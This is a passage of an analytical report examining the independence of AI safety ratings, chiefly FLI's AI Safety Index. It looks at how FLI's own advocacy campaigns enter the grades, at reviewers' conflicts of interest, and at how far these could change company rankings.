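In March 2023, FLI published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training state-of-the-art systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. One of them was Elon Musk, who later founded xAI.

In October 2025 FLI organized its next big petition, the Superintelligence Statement. Its signers "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially every cognitive task. The 30-word text leaves open who would decide that scientists agree and how much of the public must approve, so a company that signed would be agreeing to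 wait for an unknown length of time.

The signers included Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* reports that FLI hoped the conservative signers would appeal to President Trump's supporters. Stuart Russell, who sits on FLI's review panel, also signed. He wrote that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and merely required adequate safety measures.

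In 2026 FLI began appealing to voters. *Protect what's human* (Combs, 2026) reports that FLI paid for an $8 million US advertising campaign that started in February. In one 60-second advertisement, the narrator says that machines cannot raise children. Another ends with the words "Protect what's human, regulate AI." According to Dawn, the campaign targeted voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

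That is a lot of money even for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which spent $5.8 million on media and outreach in all of 2025, about 30% of its spending other than grants, according to the accounts on its finances page. The accounts don't list lobbying separately, so readers can't tell from them whether FLI spends more on grading companies or on lobbying about them. For more information, FLI refers readers to its US tax return and its entry in the EU's lobby register.

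FLI's most detailed demands are in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which Max Tegmark helped to coordinate. Its 34 principles include banning legal personhood for AI systems, requiring labels on AI-generated content and making technology executives criminally liable if their products cause serious harm. The declaration's website lists FLI, PauseAI, ControlAI, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA among its supporters. Two of the groups that OpenAI subpoenaed, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, also support it.

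Ekō collects signatures for the declaration from the public. In its petition, *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026), Ekō accuses "billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" of racing to conquer AI at all costs. FLI grades both men's companies. Ekō also says the people behind the declaration want "the largest public campaign on AI in history".

The Future of Life Institute lists the index on its home page next to the declaration and the advertising campaign as recent projects. It files the index under policy and research and the other two under communications, but their aims overlap. FLI says in its summary of the index that it wants to "empower policymakers and the public to discern genuine safety measures from empty commitments". It reports the panel's view in the conclusion to the full index that safety "can no longer rest on self-governance" and that governments must rigorously enforce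 laws such as the EU AI Act and Illinois's SB 315. Low grades support both that argument and an advertisement that tells voters to regulate AI.

### SaferAI's work on standards

SaferAI tries to influence the people who write AI rules. According to the grant description on Manifund, it has worked on the EU's Code of Practice, a set of voluntary guidelines that developers can follow to show they comply with the EU AI Act. SaferAI has also taken part in a US government consortium on AI safety and in an OECD taskforce on the G7's Hiroshima Process, under which developers publish reports on how they manage risk. It has a head of policy and a head of standards. In a 2023 article for the OECD's AI site, listed on his profile there (*Siméon Campos*), its founder argued that developing frontier AI calls for "unprecedented safety measures".

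SaferAI's ratings measure how closely developers' safety frameworks follow the risk management of older industries. No single criterion measures whether a company supports SaferAI's policies, so a sceptic can't remove the influence of its campaigning by dropping one criterion and recalculating the scores. The value of all the scores depends on whether SaferAI is right that these methods work for AI. Readers would have to judge that themselves, and SaferAI's policy work tells them little about it.

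Some of this work also overlaps with FLI's index, which has one indicator for signing the EU code and another for reporting under the Hiroshima Process. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. These indicators are less of a problem than the Superintelligence Statement because public authorities set up both schemes, so a company that joins either is not joining a rater's campaign.

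AI Lab Watch is the simplest of the three cases. Zach Stein-Perlman said openly that he worried about an existential catastrophe, but he is not known to have run petitions or advertisements through the site.

### Three indicators in FLI's index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) places all three indicators in its Information Sharing and Public Messaging domain, which has ten indicators. For the first, FLI records "whether a company has endorsed calls to prohibit superintelligence development" until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The second covers "which companies voluntarily completed and submitted FLI's detailed safety survey". The third covers "company involvement in shaping AI safety laws", including public statements, testimony and membership of lobbying coalitions.

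The reviewers saw evidence for all nine companies. The policy column below is a selection from a much longer record. SB 1047 was a California AI safety bill that failed in 2024, and SB 53 is the law California passed a year later.

| Company | Superintelligence Statement | FLI's survey | Policy engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Six staff signed, no leaders | Answered | Endorsed SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315; gave $20 million to Public First Action |
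| OpenAI | Four staff signed, no leaders | Answered | Opposed SB 1047; endorsed SB 315; its president co-founded Leading the Future |
| Google DeepMind | Five staff signed, no leaders | Answered | Opposed SB 1047; industry groups representing Google opposed SB 53 and SB 315 |
| Meta | None | Answered | Lobbied against SB 1047; an industry group it belongs to opposed SB 315 |
| Z.ai | Chief executive signed | Answered | No entry |
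| Alibaba Cloud | None | No answer | Helped draft China's binding standard for labelling AI content |
| xAI | None | No answer | Elon Musk supported SB 1047; no company position on the other laws |
| DeepSeek | None | No answer | Helped draft a voluntary Chinese security standard |
| Mistral | None | No answer | Chief executive called the EU AI Act far from ideal but workable |

FLI told the reviewers that endorsing the Statement matters because it "publicly commits organizations and individuals to restraint". It did not mention in the indicator's definition that it had organized the Statement, though it called the document "the FLI's superintelligence statement" in its notes on Z.ai under another indicator. FLI usually explains why an indicator matters, but it gave no reason for scoring participation in its own survey.

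The scale that FLI gave reviewers for the domain favors companies that support safety regulation, even though the definition of policy engagement is neutral and a company could be very engaged by fighting every bill. A company fits the description of an A if it "publicly and legislatively advocates for stronger safety and accountability standards", a C if it has "mixed or neutral positions on safety regulation", and an F if its messaging "actively undermines safety regulation". The scale also covers disclosure and cooperation with outsiders, so a company that published everything about its models but stayed out of politics would match an A on disclosure and a C on policy.

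### Should a safety grade depend on a petition?

There is a reasonable argument for scoring companies on whether their chief executives have signed the Superintelligence Statement. Several of these companies say they want to build superintelligence, so it matters whether they would accept any conditions on doing so. Outsiders can easily check who has signed, and a signature is awkward to withdraw.

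But a careful developer could refuse to sign. Its leaders might believe superintelligence could be catastrophic and still think a prohibition would fail because some governments would ignore it. The company would then lose marks on the indicator for disagreeing with FLI about the remedy, even if it took every precaution FLI could ask for.

Z.ai shows the opposite problem. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, is the only leader of a graded company who signed, but Z.ai has published no safety framework, and the panel gave it an F for both existential safety and governance. FLI quotes a criticism that leaving everything to government guidance is "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. Readers could learn little about Z.ai's preparations from Zhang's signature, though one company can't show that signatures never predict careful behaviour.

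Signatures from ordinary employees are even harder to interpret. Six people at Anthropic signed, which may mean staff feel free to disagree with their employer in public. Their signatures don't commit Anthropic to anything, and a company with more staff will tend to have more signers.

FLI also has a conflict of interest, because it gives extra marks to companies whose chief executives sign, and each signature makes its campaign look stronger. Those companies may well have better safety practices, but readers would learn more if FLI examined the practices directly.

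Zhang's signature may also have counted twice. FLI listed it again as evidence for its indicator on extreme-risk transparency, where companies score higher for talking publicly about possible catastrophes. This is arguably a fourth indicator tied to FLI's cause. As evidence for it, FLI also quotes Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, as saying that warnings about extreme risks are often "distraction tactics". His statement counts against Mistral under FLI's criteria, though someone who shares his view would consider it honest.

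### Credit for answering FLI's questions

Participation in FLI's survey fits better in a domain about information sharing. Much of what raters need to know is not public, and FLI publishes the answers in full, so competitors and critics can use them too. Meta, for example, used the survey to describe parts of its whistleblowing policy that it hasn't published itself.

But useful survey answers already help a company elsewhere in the index. FLI's staff rated the quality of each company's whistleblowing policy for the governance domain. They gave Google 5.6 out of 10, almost as much as Anthropic's 5.7, and named the survey as their source for Google. Google could therefore benefit from both the content of its answers and the fact that it responded.

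The participation indicator also doesn't distinguish full from partial answers. Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped the survey's 16 whistleblowing questions this year by replying that nothing had changed. FLI records both as having submitted a response, the same as Anthropic, which answered the section at length.

The five companies that answered all ranked above the four that didn't. Answering probably helps a company's ranking, because it gives reviewers more evidence of good practice. Companies with good practices also have more reason to answer. The ranking doesn't show how much each effect contributed, but both can occur without FLI punishing companies for not answering.

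### Credit for supporting regulation

The strongest argument for scoring policy engagement is that a company's lobbying shows whether it would accept binding safety rules. Many of the companies' safety measures are voluntary, and a company can drop a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive. An index that left out lobbying would also miss gaps between what a company's leaders say about AI's dangers and how the company acts on policy. FLI's reviewers saw such a gap at Google DeepMind, whose chief executive, Demis Hassabis, speaks often about those dangers while Google was "largely uncooperative on policy".

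But a company may oppose a bill because it is badly written. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that the bill's requirements would hinder innovation and put US companies at a disadvantage. In 2026 it endorsed SB 315, which requires outside audits. It may have judged each bill on its merits, or it may have changed its position because opposition had begun to hurt the company. FLI reports that reviewers singled out OpenAI's "shifting posture", and the criticisms it quotes suggest that they believed the second explanation.

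The reviewers also faulted OpenAI for opposing SB 53, but the Future of Life Institute's grading sheet lists OpenAI as having "no public stance" on that law. The same sheet describes a letter in which OpenAI urged California's governor to align with federal and global rules instead of adding state requirements. A reviewer could reasonably read that letter as opposition, or could follow the sheet's summary and conclude that OpenAI had stayed neutral.

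Some of the evidence is about people and groups that a company doesn't fully control. FLI's entry for OpenAI lists Greg Brockman's role in founding Leading the Future, but also includes OpenAI's statement that it does not directly fund any super PACs. The entries for Google and Meta list industry groups' opposition to SB 315. Both companies could leave those groups, so they bear some responsibility, but a trade association's letter is weaker evidence of a company's views than the company's own testimony.

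A developer that can't pay a rater might still improve its grade by paying a group that wants similar laws to the rater. FLI refuses money from Anthropic, but it put the company's $20 million gift to Public First Action first in the policy evidence on Anthropic, and the reviewers judged Anthropic's policy engagement generally positive.

FLI could avoid much of this by scoring how openly companies lobby. A company would earn full marks if it published every bill it tried to influence, the changes it asked for and how much it spent. Under that rule, a company that fought SB 315 openly would do better than one that paid others to fight it quietly. FLI could still describe companies' positions in the text, where readers could judge them.

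### How far the three indicators could change the result

If reviewers weighted the ten information-sharing indicators evenly, each would make up one-sixtieth of the overall score. Marks range from 0 to 4.3, so one indicator could separate two companies by at most 0.07 points, and all three together could separate them by about 0.22.

Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 and OpenAI leads Google DeepMind by 0.27, so with evenly weighted indicators, the three indicators could not have decided the order of the top three companies. Adding extreme-risk transparency as a fourth would raise their maximum possible effect to 0.29, slightly more than the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The real effect should be much smaller than either maximum, because all three companies answered the survey and none of their leaders signed the Statement. The main difference between them on the three indicators is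 therefore their policy record.

Several gaps lower down are smaller than 0.22. xAI is 0.18 ahead of DeepSeek, which is 0.14 ahead of Mistral. But none of these three signed the Statement or answered the survey, so again only policy engagement could separate them, and it is worth at most 0.07.

Z.ai and Alibaba are the exception, because FLI's campaign may well have decided which of them placed fifth. Z.ai is ahead by 0.01 and has both a signature and a survey response, while Alibaba has neither. If the indicators are weighted evenly, an advantage of 0.6 grade points on just one of those two would be enough to produce that lead.

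A small change in marks would alter the letter grades more easily than the ranking. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+, the grade it had in the previous edition. Raising its mark for policy engagement from, say, a D to a C+ would have closed that gap. Anthropic is 0.04 short of a B-. If its chief executive had signed the Statement and reviewers had raised that mark from an F to a B-, Anthropic would have received the only overall B- in the index.

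### The same test without even weights

These sums assume equal weights, but reviewers choose their own, and FLI keeps their individual grades confidential. A reviewer who cared only about policy could base a company's whole information-sharing grade on it. If all the reviewers in the domain did that, one indicator could create a 0.72-point gap between two companies.

A harsher test removes the whole domain, so the weighting of its indicators no longer matters. FLI publishes only letters for the domains, but each letter covers a known range, and the overall scores suggest that FLI rounds down. For example, Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+, although it is closer to a B-. Anthropic's six domain scores must add up to about 15.96, which is six times 2.66. Its B+ for information sharing means a score from 3.3 to just under 3.7. The other five domains therefore add up to between 12.26 and 12.66, an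 average of 2.45 to 2.53.

The same method works for existential safety, the domain closest to FLI's central concern. Averaging the other five letter grades gives Anthropic about 2.8, OpenAI 2.3 and Google DeepMind 2.1. The rounding makes these figures slightly low, and the ranges below correct for it.

| Company | Published score | Without Information Sharing | Without Existential Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
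| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.45–2.53 | 2.85–2.93 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.14–2.20 | 2.40–2.48 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.81–1.87 | 2.15–2.21 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.24–1.32 | 1.44–1.58 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.80–0.86 | 0.92–1.06 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.78–0.84 | 0.90–1.04 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.52–0.58 | 0.64–0.78 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.20–0.26 | 0.26–0.40 |

The companies rank in the same order in both columns, except that the ranges for Z.ai and Alibaba overlap, so those two could swap places. Anthropic's lead does not depend on how reviewers judged petitions, surveys or lobbying in the information-sharing domain. Removing that domain lowers every company's score or leaves it about the same, so the campaign-related indicators don't lower the industry's grades either. The existential safety domain, by contrast, lowers the scores of the top four companies by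 about 0.1 to 0.3 points each, and those of Z.ai and Alibaba by less than 0.2. For xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the ranges are too wide to tell whether it lowers their scores. Without the existential safety domain, Anthropic would have received a B-, and OpenAI would have kept its C+.

### The argument over pausing

Removing a domain leaves the reviewers' beliefs in the other five. FLI's longest-running demand, that developers be ready to pause, also affects the safety frameworks domain, where reviewers criticized companies for weakening their pause commitments. FLI's first recommendation to Anthropic is to reverse that weakening.

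The companies had made these commitments themselves, so a reviewer who had never heard of FLI's 2023 letter could still mark a company down for breaking them. But according to FLI, the panelists went further and stressed that each company must treat its promise as "a genuine and unilateral red line", which means stopping even if its competitors carry on.

People who are equally worried about AI disagree about whether a developer's pause should be conditional on its competitors. The usual argument for the condition is that if the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead, and the world may end up no safer. The panel answers that when every company waits for the others, nobody stops and standards fall everywhere. Both arguments depend on how companies and governments would behave in a situation that hasn't happened yet. A reviewer who accepts the first might see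 Anthropic's new policy as more honest than the old one, while one who accepts the second will see it as a broken safeguard.

FLI also gives companies credit for supporting a slowdown. In its summary of OpenAI's progress, it notes that the company "called for global governance institutions to slow development when needed". In the introduction, however, FLI's staff complain that Anthropic's and OpenAI's recent calls for a pause, and support for one from Google DeepMind's chief executive, are conditional on competitors in several countries stopping at the same time.

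The grading sheets don't show how many points anyone took off for the weakened pause commitments. Even with the penalty, Anthropic received a B- for its safety framework, the highest grade in that domain.

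## Who the expert reviewers are: past employers, grants and public positions

FLI's staff decide what evidence goes into the index, but the review panel decides how much a weakened pause commitment or an unsigned petition should lower a company's grade. Eleven people have sat on the panel since 2024. In its biographies of them, FLI mentions only one who has worked at a company the index grades. Ties to FLI's causes are easier to find. One current reviewer founded a group that campaigns for AI laws and whose disclosed supporters include FLI, and several have signed FLI's petitions.

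### Eleven people in four editions

The table draws on the biographies in all four editions of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) index, beginning with *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). The last column covers FLI's 2023 pause letter and the Superintelligence Statement.

| Reviewer | Editions | Post | Company work FLI names | Advocacy or government roles | Signatures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
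| David Krueger | All four | University of Montreal | None | Founded Evitable; founding research director at the UK AI Security Institute | Pause letter |
| Tegan Maharaj | All four | HEC Montréal | None | None named | None |
| Sneha Revanur | All four | Encode | None | Founder and president of Encode | None |
| Stuart Russell | All four | UC Berkeley | None | None named | Both |
| Sharon Li | Winter 2025, Summer 2026 | University of Wisconsin-Madison | None | None named | None |
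| Yi Zeng | Winter 2025, Summer 2026 | Renmin University | None | Dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance; UN adviser | Pause letter |
| Robert Trager | Summer 2026 | University of Oxford | Advises unnamed "industry leaders" | Advises governments | None |
| Jessica Newman | 2024, Summer 2025, Winter 2025 | UC Berkeley | None | Contributes to US, EU and OECD work on AI rules | None |
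| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Summer 2025, Winter 2025 | MIT | None | None named | None |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2024 | University of Montreal | None | None named | Both |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | 2024 | Carnegie Mellon | Visiting researcher at Google | None named | None |

The signatures column is the least complete. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) lists only the most prominent signers, including Bengio, Russell and Zeng. Krueger's name comes from Careersettler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a blogger's copy of a longer list. The Future of Life Institute publicized Bengio's and Russell's support for the Superintelligence Statement, but more than 130,000 people have signed it, and other reviewers may be among them.

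Krueger, Maharaj, Revanur and Russell have served on all four panels, filling 16 of the 28 places. Reviewers from UC Berkeley or Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, held five of the seven places in 2024, four of six in Summer 2025, four of eight in Winter 2025 and three of seven in 2026.

FLI has therefore widened the panel geographically. That doesn't guarantee a wider range of opinion, since Zeng in Beijing and Russell in Berkeley signed the same pause letter.

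### Jobs and money from the industry

In 2024 FLI looked for reviewers in academia rather than industry, to reduce potential conflicts of interest. Kasirzadeh's earlier post at Google is the only company job in any of the biographies. But each biography is only a few sentences long and mostly covers current posts and prizes, and FLI does not print the reviewers' CVs alongside. Internships at large AI companies are common among machine learning researchers, but biographies this short could easily omit them and would also omit shareholdings.

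A past job can bias a reviewer's grade in either direction. A former employee may have friends at the company, own its stock or hope to go back, or she may have left angry. She may also be the best judge on the panel, because she knows that nobody has been assigned to carry out an impressive policy, or that a vague policy describes careful work. But a confidentiality agreement may stop her from explaining what she knows, and then nobody else can check the grade she bases on it.

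Google DeepMind's results in 2024 show how little one reviewer could do alone. With Kasirzadeh on the panel, the company came second with 1.55 points, ahead of OpenAI with 1.32. By Winter 2025 she had left and OpenAI had overtaken it. If all seven reviewers in 2024 graded every domain, she could have created Google DeepMind's lead over OpenAI by herself only by marking it about 1.6 points too high throughout. She would have had to give it a B- or better instead of a D in every domain, which her colleagues or FLI's staff would probably have noticed.

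Hope of a future job affects even people who have never worked in industry. Machine learning professors send students to AI companies as interns and employees, and a professor who publicly gave Google a failing grade might worry about their students' job prospects. Advising companies raises similar questions. FLI says that Trager regularly advises industry leaders, but it doesn't say which ones or whether they pay him.

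Two of the academic reviewers, Kasirzadeh and Hadfield-Menell, have held fellowships from Schmidt Sciences, according to the Future of Life Institute's 2024 press release and its Summer 2025 summary. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, who invested in Anthropic's first large funding round. The tie is remote, since the fellows gain nothing if Anthropic's shares rise, but choosing professors over company staff doesn't rule out industry money.

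Government work can also create ties. Krueger helped found the UK institute that tests developers' models, so he may judge a company's openness to outside testing partly by how it treated his former colleagues. Zeng sits on a national committee on AI governance in China, according to the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 biographies. FLI's 2026 index says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect China's regulations, so he may be grading the effects of rules he has advised on.

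The scores contain no evidence that Zeng has helped Chinese companies. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, scored 1.11 in 2024, when he was not a reviewer, and 1.12 in Winter 2025, when he was. Every other company graded in both editions gained at least 0.4 points.

### Revanur, Encode and FLI

Revanur has the most direct ties to FLI's campaigning. In October 2023 her organization, then called Encode Justice, published a joint open letter with FLI calling for three US policies on AI, according to FLI's list of open letters. She joined FLI's first panel the following year. The Stanford Review pointed out that FLI is one of Encode's disclosed supporters. Her biography in the index mentions neither the letter nor the support.

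Revanur also has an interest in some of the evidence, because Encode worked on SB 53 and the index records whether each company backed or opposed that law. If she graded companies' policy engagement, she was judging them partly on whether they had supported a bill her own organization worked on. The Future of Life Institute does not say who graded which domain, so readers can't tell whether she did.

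Her position towards OpenAI is also awkward, because the company subpoenaed Encode in 2025. If one of seven reviewers marked OpenAI down by a full letter in a single domain, its overall score would fall by 0.024 points, and OpenAI missed a C+ in July 2026 by 0.02. Nothing published suggests that Revanur did this, and she could just as well have graded generously to avoid suspicion. FLI could avoid the problem by not having her grade OpenAI.

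FLI says it selected the panel for its "absence of conflicts of interest". That may be true of the reviewers' ties to the companies, but Revanur's organization has support from FLI, which publishes the grades.

### Grants to reviewers' organizations

Some reviewers' organizations also depend partly on Jaan Tallinn, the FLI director and Anthropic investor. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that he give money to four organizations with links to past or present reviewers:

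| Organization | Reviewer | Sum recommended | Of which matching pledge | Share from the fairness track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Trager | $756,000 | $696,000 | $318,000 |
| Encode | Revanur | $516,000 | None | None |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Trager | $311,000 | None | $154,000 |
| BERI-CLTC Collaboration | Newman | $141,000 | None | $141,000 |

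Trager directs the Oxford initiative and leads GovAI's work on international governance. The last grant supports a collaboration with Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, which houses the program Newman directs. Most of GovAI's grant (92%) depended on other donors giving too.

Trager joined the panel only in 2026, so the 2025 recommendations can't have been a reward for his grades, but Newman and Revanur were already reviewers that year. All three could reasonably expect their organizations to apply again, and Tallinn has a say in how much those organizations would get. But a reviewer who wanted to please him would have to guess which grades he'd like.

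Kasirzadeh connects the panel to the fund more directly. She and Newman both reviewed companies for FLI in 2024, and in 2025 Kasirzadeh was one of three recommenders on the fund's fairness track. That track recommended $1.8 million in total, of which $613,000, about a third, was for the organizations linked to Trager and Newman.

Kasirzadeh was no longer on FLI's panel by then, and the fund doesn't publish how highly she valued each application, so the other two recommenders may have been more enthusiastic than she was. It is also unsurprising for a specialist in AI ethics to think well of other specialists. Still, the overlap shows that people who grade AI companies may later judge each other's grant applications. A reviewer who disagreed sharply with the rest of the panel might later need a grant from someone who remembered the disagreement.

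FLI also makes large grants to other charities. Its biographies of the reviewers don't mention grants to the reviewers' employers, so readers of the index cannot tell whether FLI has funded any reviewer's organization besides Encode.

### What the reviewers have said and signed

Three current reviewers have publicly said that AI could cause human extinction. Krueger initiated the *Statement on AI Risk*, a 2023 declaration that reducing this risk should be a global priority, and the Center for AI Safety lists him, Li and Russell among its signers. Anthropic's president, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer and an xAI co-founder also signed, so fear of extinction doesn't separate the panel from the companies it grades. The signers could share this fear and still disagree completely about whether Anthropic is doing enough.

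The pause letter is a better guide to how a reviewer might grade. Its signers asked laboratories to halt training for six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They also wanted new safety protocols, audited by independent outside experts, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A reviewer who still held companies to that standard would find it hard to give any of them a high grade for existential safety.

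When FLI published the Winter 2025 edition, Russell said he was looking for proof that companies could cut the annual risk of losing control to one in 100 million, in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. He said companies admitted the risk could be one in ten or even one in three. If one in ten were an annual figure, a company would have to reduce the risk by a factor of ten million to meet his standard.

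Few people would insist on so strict a limit, but a much looser one could lead to the same grades. A reviewer who would accept a risk of one in a thousand would still want a hundredfold reduction. Russell's grades therefore depend less on his strict limit than on his view that the risk is already high. A reviewer who thought the risk negligible might give the same company a B for publishing useful research.

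Krueger is at least as outspoken. In a comment that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published with the July 2026 grades, he called companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". FLI's Summer 2025 biography of him listed advocacy as part of his work. The 2026 biography doesn't mention advocacy, but adds that he founded Evitable. It doesn't explain what Evitable does, though Fortune (2026) describes it as a nonprofit.

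Maharaj has different worries. In Winter 2025 she spoke of chatbots that carry out pervasive surveillance, encourage children to kill themselves and produce psychosis in long-term users. She could give a company a low grade for harms that have already happened, whatever she thinks of superintelligence. The panel's members may therefore be harsh for different reasons, which would make their agreement somewhat more informative than if they all shared the same fear.

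### What averaging leaves in

FLI averages the reviewers' grades, which works well against individual mistakes. Suppose a company deserves 2.5 points in a domain with four reviewers. Two grade it 0.6 and 0.3 points too high, and the other two grade it 0.5 and 0.4 points too low. The errors cancel, and the average is 2.5.

Now suppose all four also take off half a point because they distrust any company that is trying to build superintelligence. The average falls to 2.0, and it would stay there if FLI recruited 40 more reviewers who shared this distrust. Replacing one of the original four with someone who didn't share it would raise the average only to 2.125.

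Statisticians measure the problem by the correlation between reviewers' errors, written ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If σ² is the variance of one reviewer's errors and n is the number of reviewers, the variance of their average is:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

With seven reviewers and no correlation between them, the variance of their average grade is a seventh of one reviewer's. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 57% of one reviewer's, so the seven are equivalent to only 1.75 independent reviewers. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to no more than two. The correlation between FLI's reviewers is unknown, because outsiders would need the individual grades to estimate it.

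An error shared by all the reviewers does not necessarily change the ranking. If every reviewer took half a point off every company, adding it back would raise Anthropic from a C+ to a B and leave the companies in the same order. But if the reviewers all favored a particular precaution, such as a published safety framework, that could change the order as well as the grades, because some companies have one and others don't.

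Changes in the panel are a weak test of how much the grades depend on its members. Newman and Hadfield-Menell left after Winter 2025 and Trager joined, but none of the top three companies' scores moved by more than 0.07 points. We would expect such stable scores if the panel were reading the evidence accurately, but also if Trager shared the outlook of the people he replaced. Trager was also the only one of the seven reviewers who had not graded before.

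The Future of Life Institute concedes in the index that "panelists' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments". It could show readers how much by publishing the range of grades in each domain. Four Ds average 1.0, and so do two Cs and two Fs, but the range would show that the experts disagreed in the second case. Publishing it would not identify any reviewer. A narrow range would be harder to interpret, since reviewers may agree because the evidence is clear or because they think alike.

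### What volunteering and confidentiality protect

The reviewers are volunteers, so they have no fee to lose if FLI dislikes their grades. But people who volunteer for such a project probably already think AI safety is important and neglected, since those who consider catastrophic risk a distraction have less reason to take part.

Volunteers also have limited time. FLI sent the reviewers the grading sheets on 3 June, and Axios had reported the results by 7 July. The sheets run to about 85 pages, not counting the companies' survey answers. Reviewers with full-time jobs can't recheck much of the evidence, so they have to trust the staff's selection. This gives FLI's staff influence over the grades even if they never discuss a grade with a reviewer.

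Reviewers also do not control how FLI uses their work. When FLI released the Summer 2025 edition, it quoted Max Tegmark as saying the findings revealed that "the only solution is legally binding safety standards". A reviewer who gave low grades but preferred voluntary standards would have helped FLI argue for a law. The reviewer could object or resign, but the published grades would remain.

Keeping individual grades confidential protects reviewers mainly from the companies. A professor can give Google a failing grade without risking a student's internship, and OpenAI cannot see which reviewer graded it most harshly. Confidentiality protects reviewers less from FLI, whose staff presumably see the grades when they calculate the averages. It therefore helps reviewers who depend on FLI's goodwill the least, and it also prevents readers from checking whether that dependence has affected their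 grades.

### SaferAI's staff

SaferAI has no outside panel, so its scores come from people who depend on it for their jobs. The two colleagues who check the scores can catch a misread document but are less likely to notice an assumption that everyone at SaferAI shares.

Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, also appears in Careersettler's copy of the pause letter's signatures, with SaferAI as his affiliation. He and several of FLI's reviewers therefore wanted the same halt in 2023. Campos chose SaferAI's purpose and sits on its board, but his signature is not evidence of what the researchers who do the scoring believe.

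SaferAI has disclosed that it worked on G42's safety framework, which it later graded. Readers would also need to know whether any of its scorers or advisers used to work for a company it rates. The possible biases are the same as for FLI's reviewers.

But SaferAI publishes its reasoning, which would make biased scores easier to spot. If a former OpenAI employee gave OpenAI 50% on a criterion and a rival 25% for nearly the same wording, a reader could find both passages and complain. A reviewer for FLI could favor a former employer in the same way without anyone outside noticing.

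### How scarce are experts without ties?

Raters can reply that there are hardly any reviewers without ties. Judging whether a company properly tested a model for dangerous abilities requires knowing how such tests work, and most people learn that at an AI company, at a government institute that works with the companies, or at a university or nonprofit funded by donors who worry about AI. If FLI excluded everyone with a tie to the industry, the donors or a campaign, the remaining reviewers might not know enough to judge the tests.

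FLI has filled 28 panel places with only 11 people, which is consistent with this explanation but also with FLI simply liking the reviewers it had. Many computer scientists have no connection to FLI or Tallinn. Judging a whistleblowing policy or a chain of command doesn't require experience with AI, so an employment lawyer or a nuclear safety inspector could grade governance. FLI could also invite a specialist who favours open models, which would address part of Mistral's complaint about the panel's idea of safety.

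A shortage of experts without ties would not justify leaving reviewers' ties out of the index. In its 2026 survey, FLI told companies to describe their financial ties, governance ties and commercial relationships with each outside evaluator that tests their models. In the Winter 2025 index, it also advised Google DeepMind to ensure that its evaluators were not "selectively chosen and compensated". FLI selects its own reviewers, and it could publish their answers to the same survey questions on a single page.

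## What other fields show about who pays a rater

No known published study has measured whether funding changes AI safety ratings. The closest, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, examines who funds safety tests rather than ratings. It traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, to the organization that ran it and that organization's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some received money from developers whose models they helped test. The outside evaluators' funding came from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was more concentrated than chance would explain.

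The study shows who pays, but it doesn't test whether the money changed any result. To test that, researchers would need to compare judgments of the same company under two funding arrangements, and few people have been in a position to try. When Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside AI assessment in January 2026, they had to rely on their own experience wherever they could find no published source.

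Researchers in finance, pollution control and medicine have had more evidence to study. Most have studied payment by the party under review, an arrangement that FLI, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch avoid.

### When the rated party pays

Until 1974 the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its bond ratings. It then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's already did, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. While S&P still charged investors, it rated bonds lower on average than Moody's did. After the switch its ratings rose, and the difference disappeared.

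Moody's charged issuers throughout, so the comparison makes it unlikely that S&P's ratings rose simply because bonds had become safer. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds expected to bring in higher fees, where the agency had more to gain from being generous, or bonds of lower credit quality, where the issuer had more need of a generous rating.

This supports the AI raters' refusal to charge the companies they grade. It also suggests checking individual grades for a donor's influence, because a bias confined to a few cases might not show up in a rater's average grade. For Jaan Tallinn's money, that would mean comparing Anthropic's grades with its competitors'.

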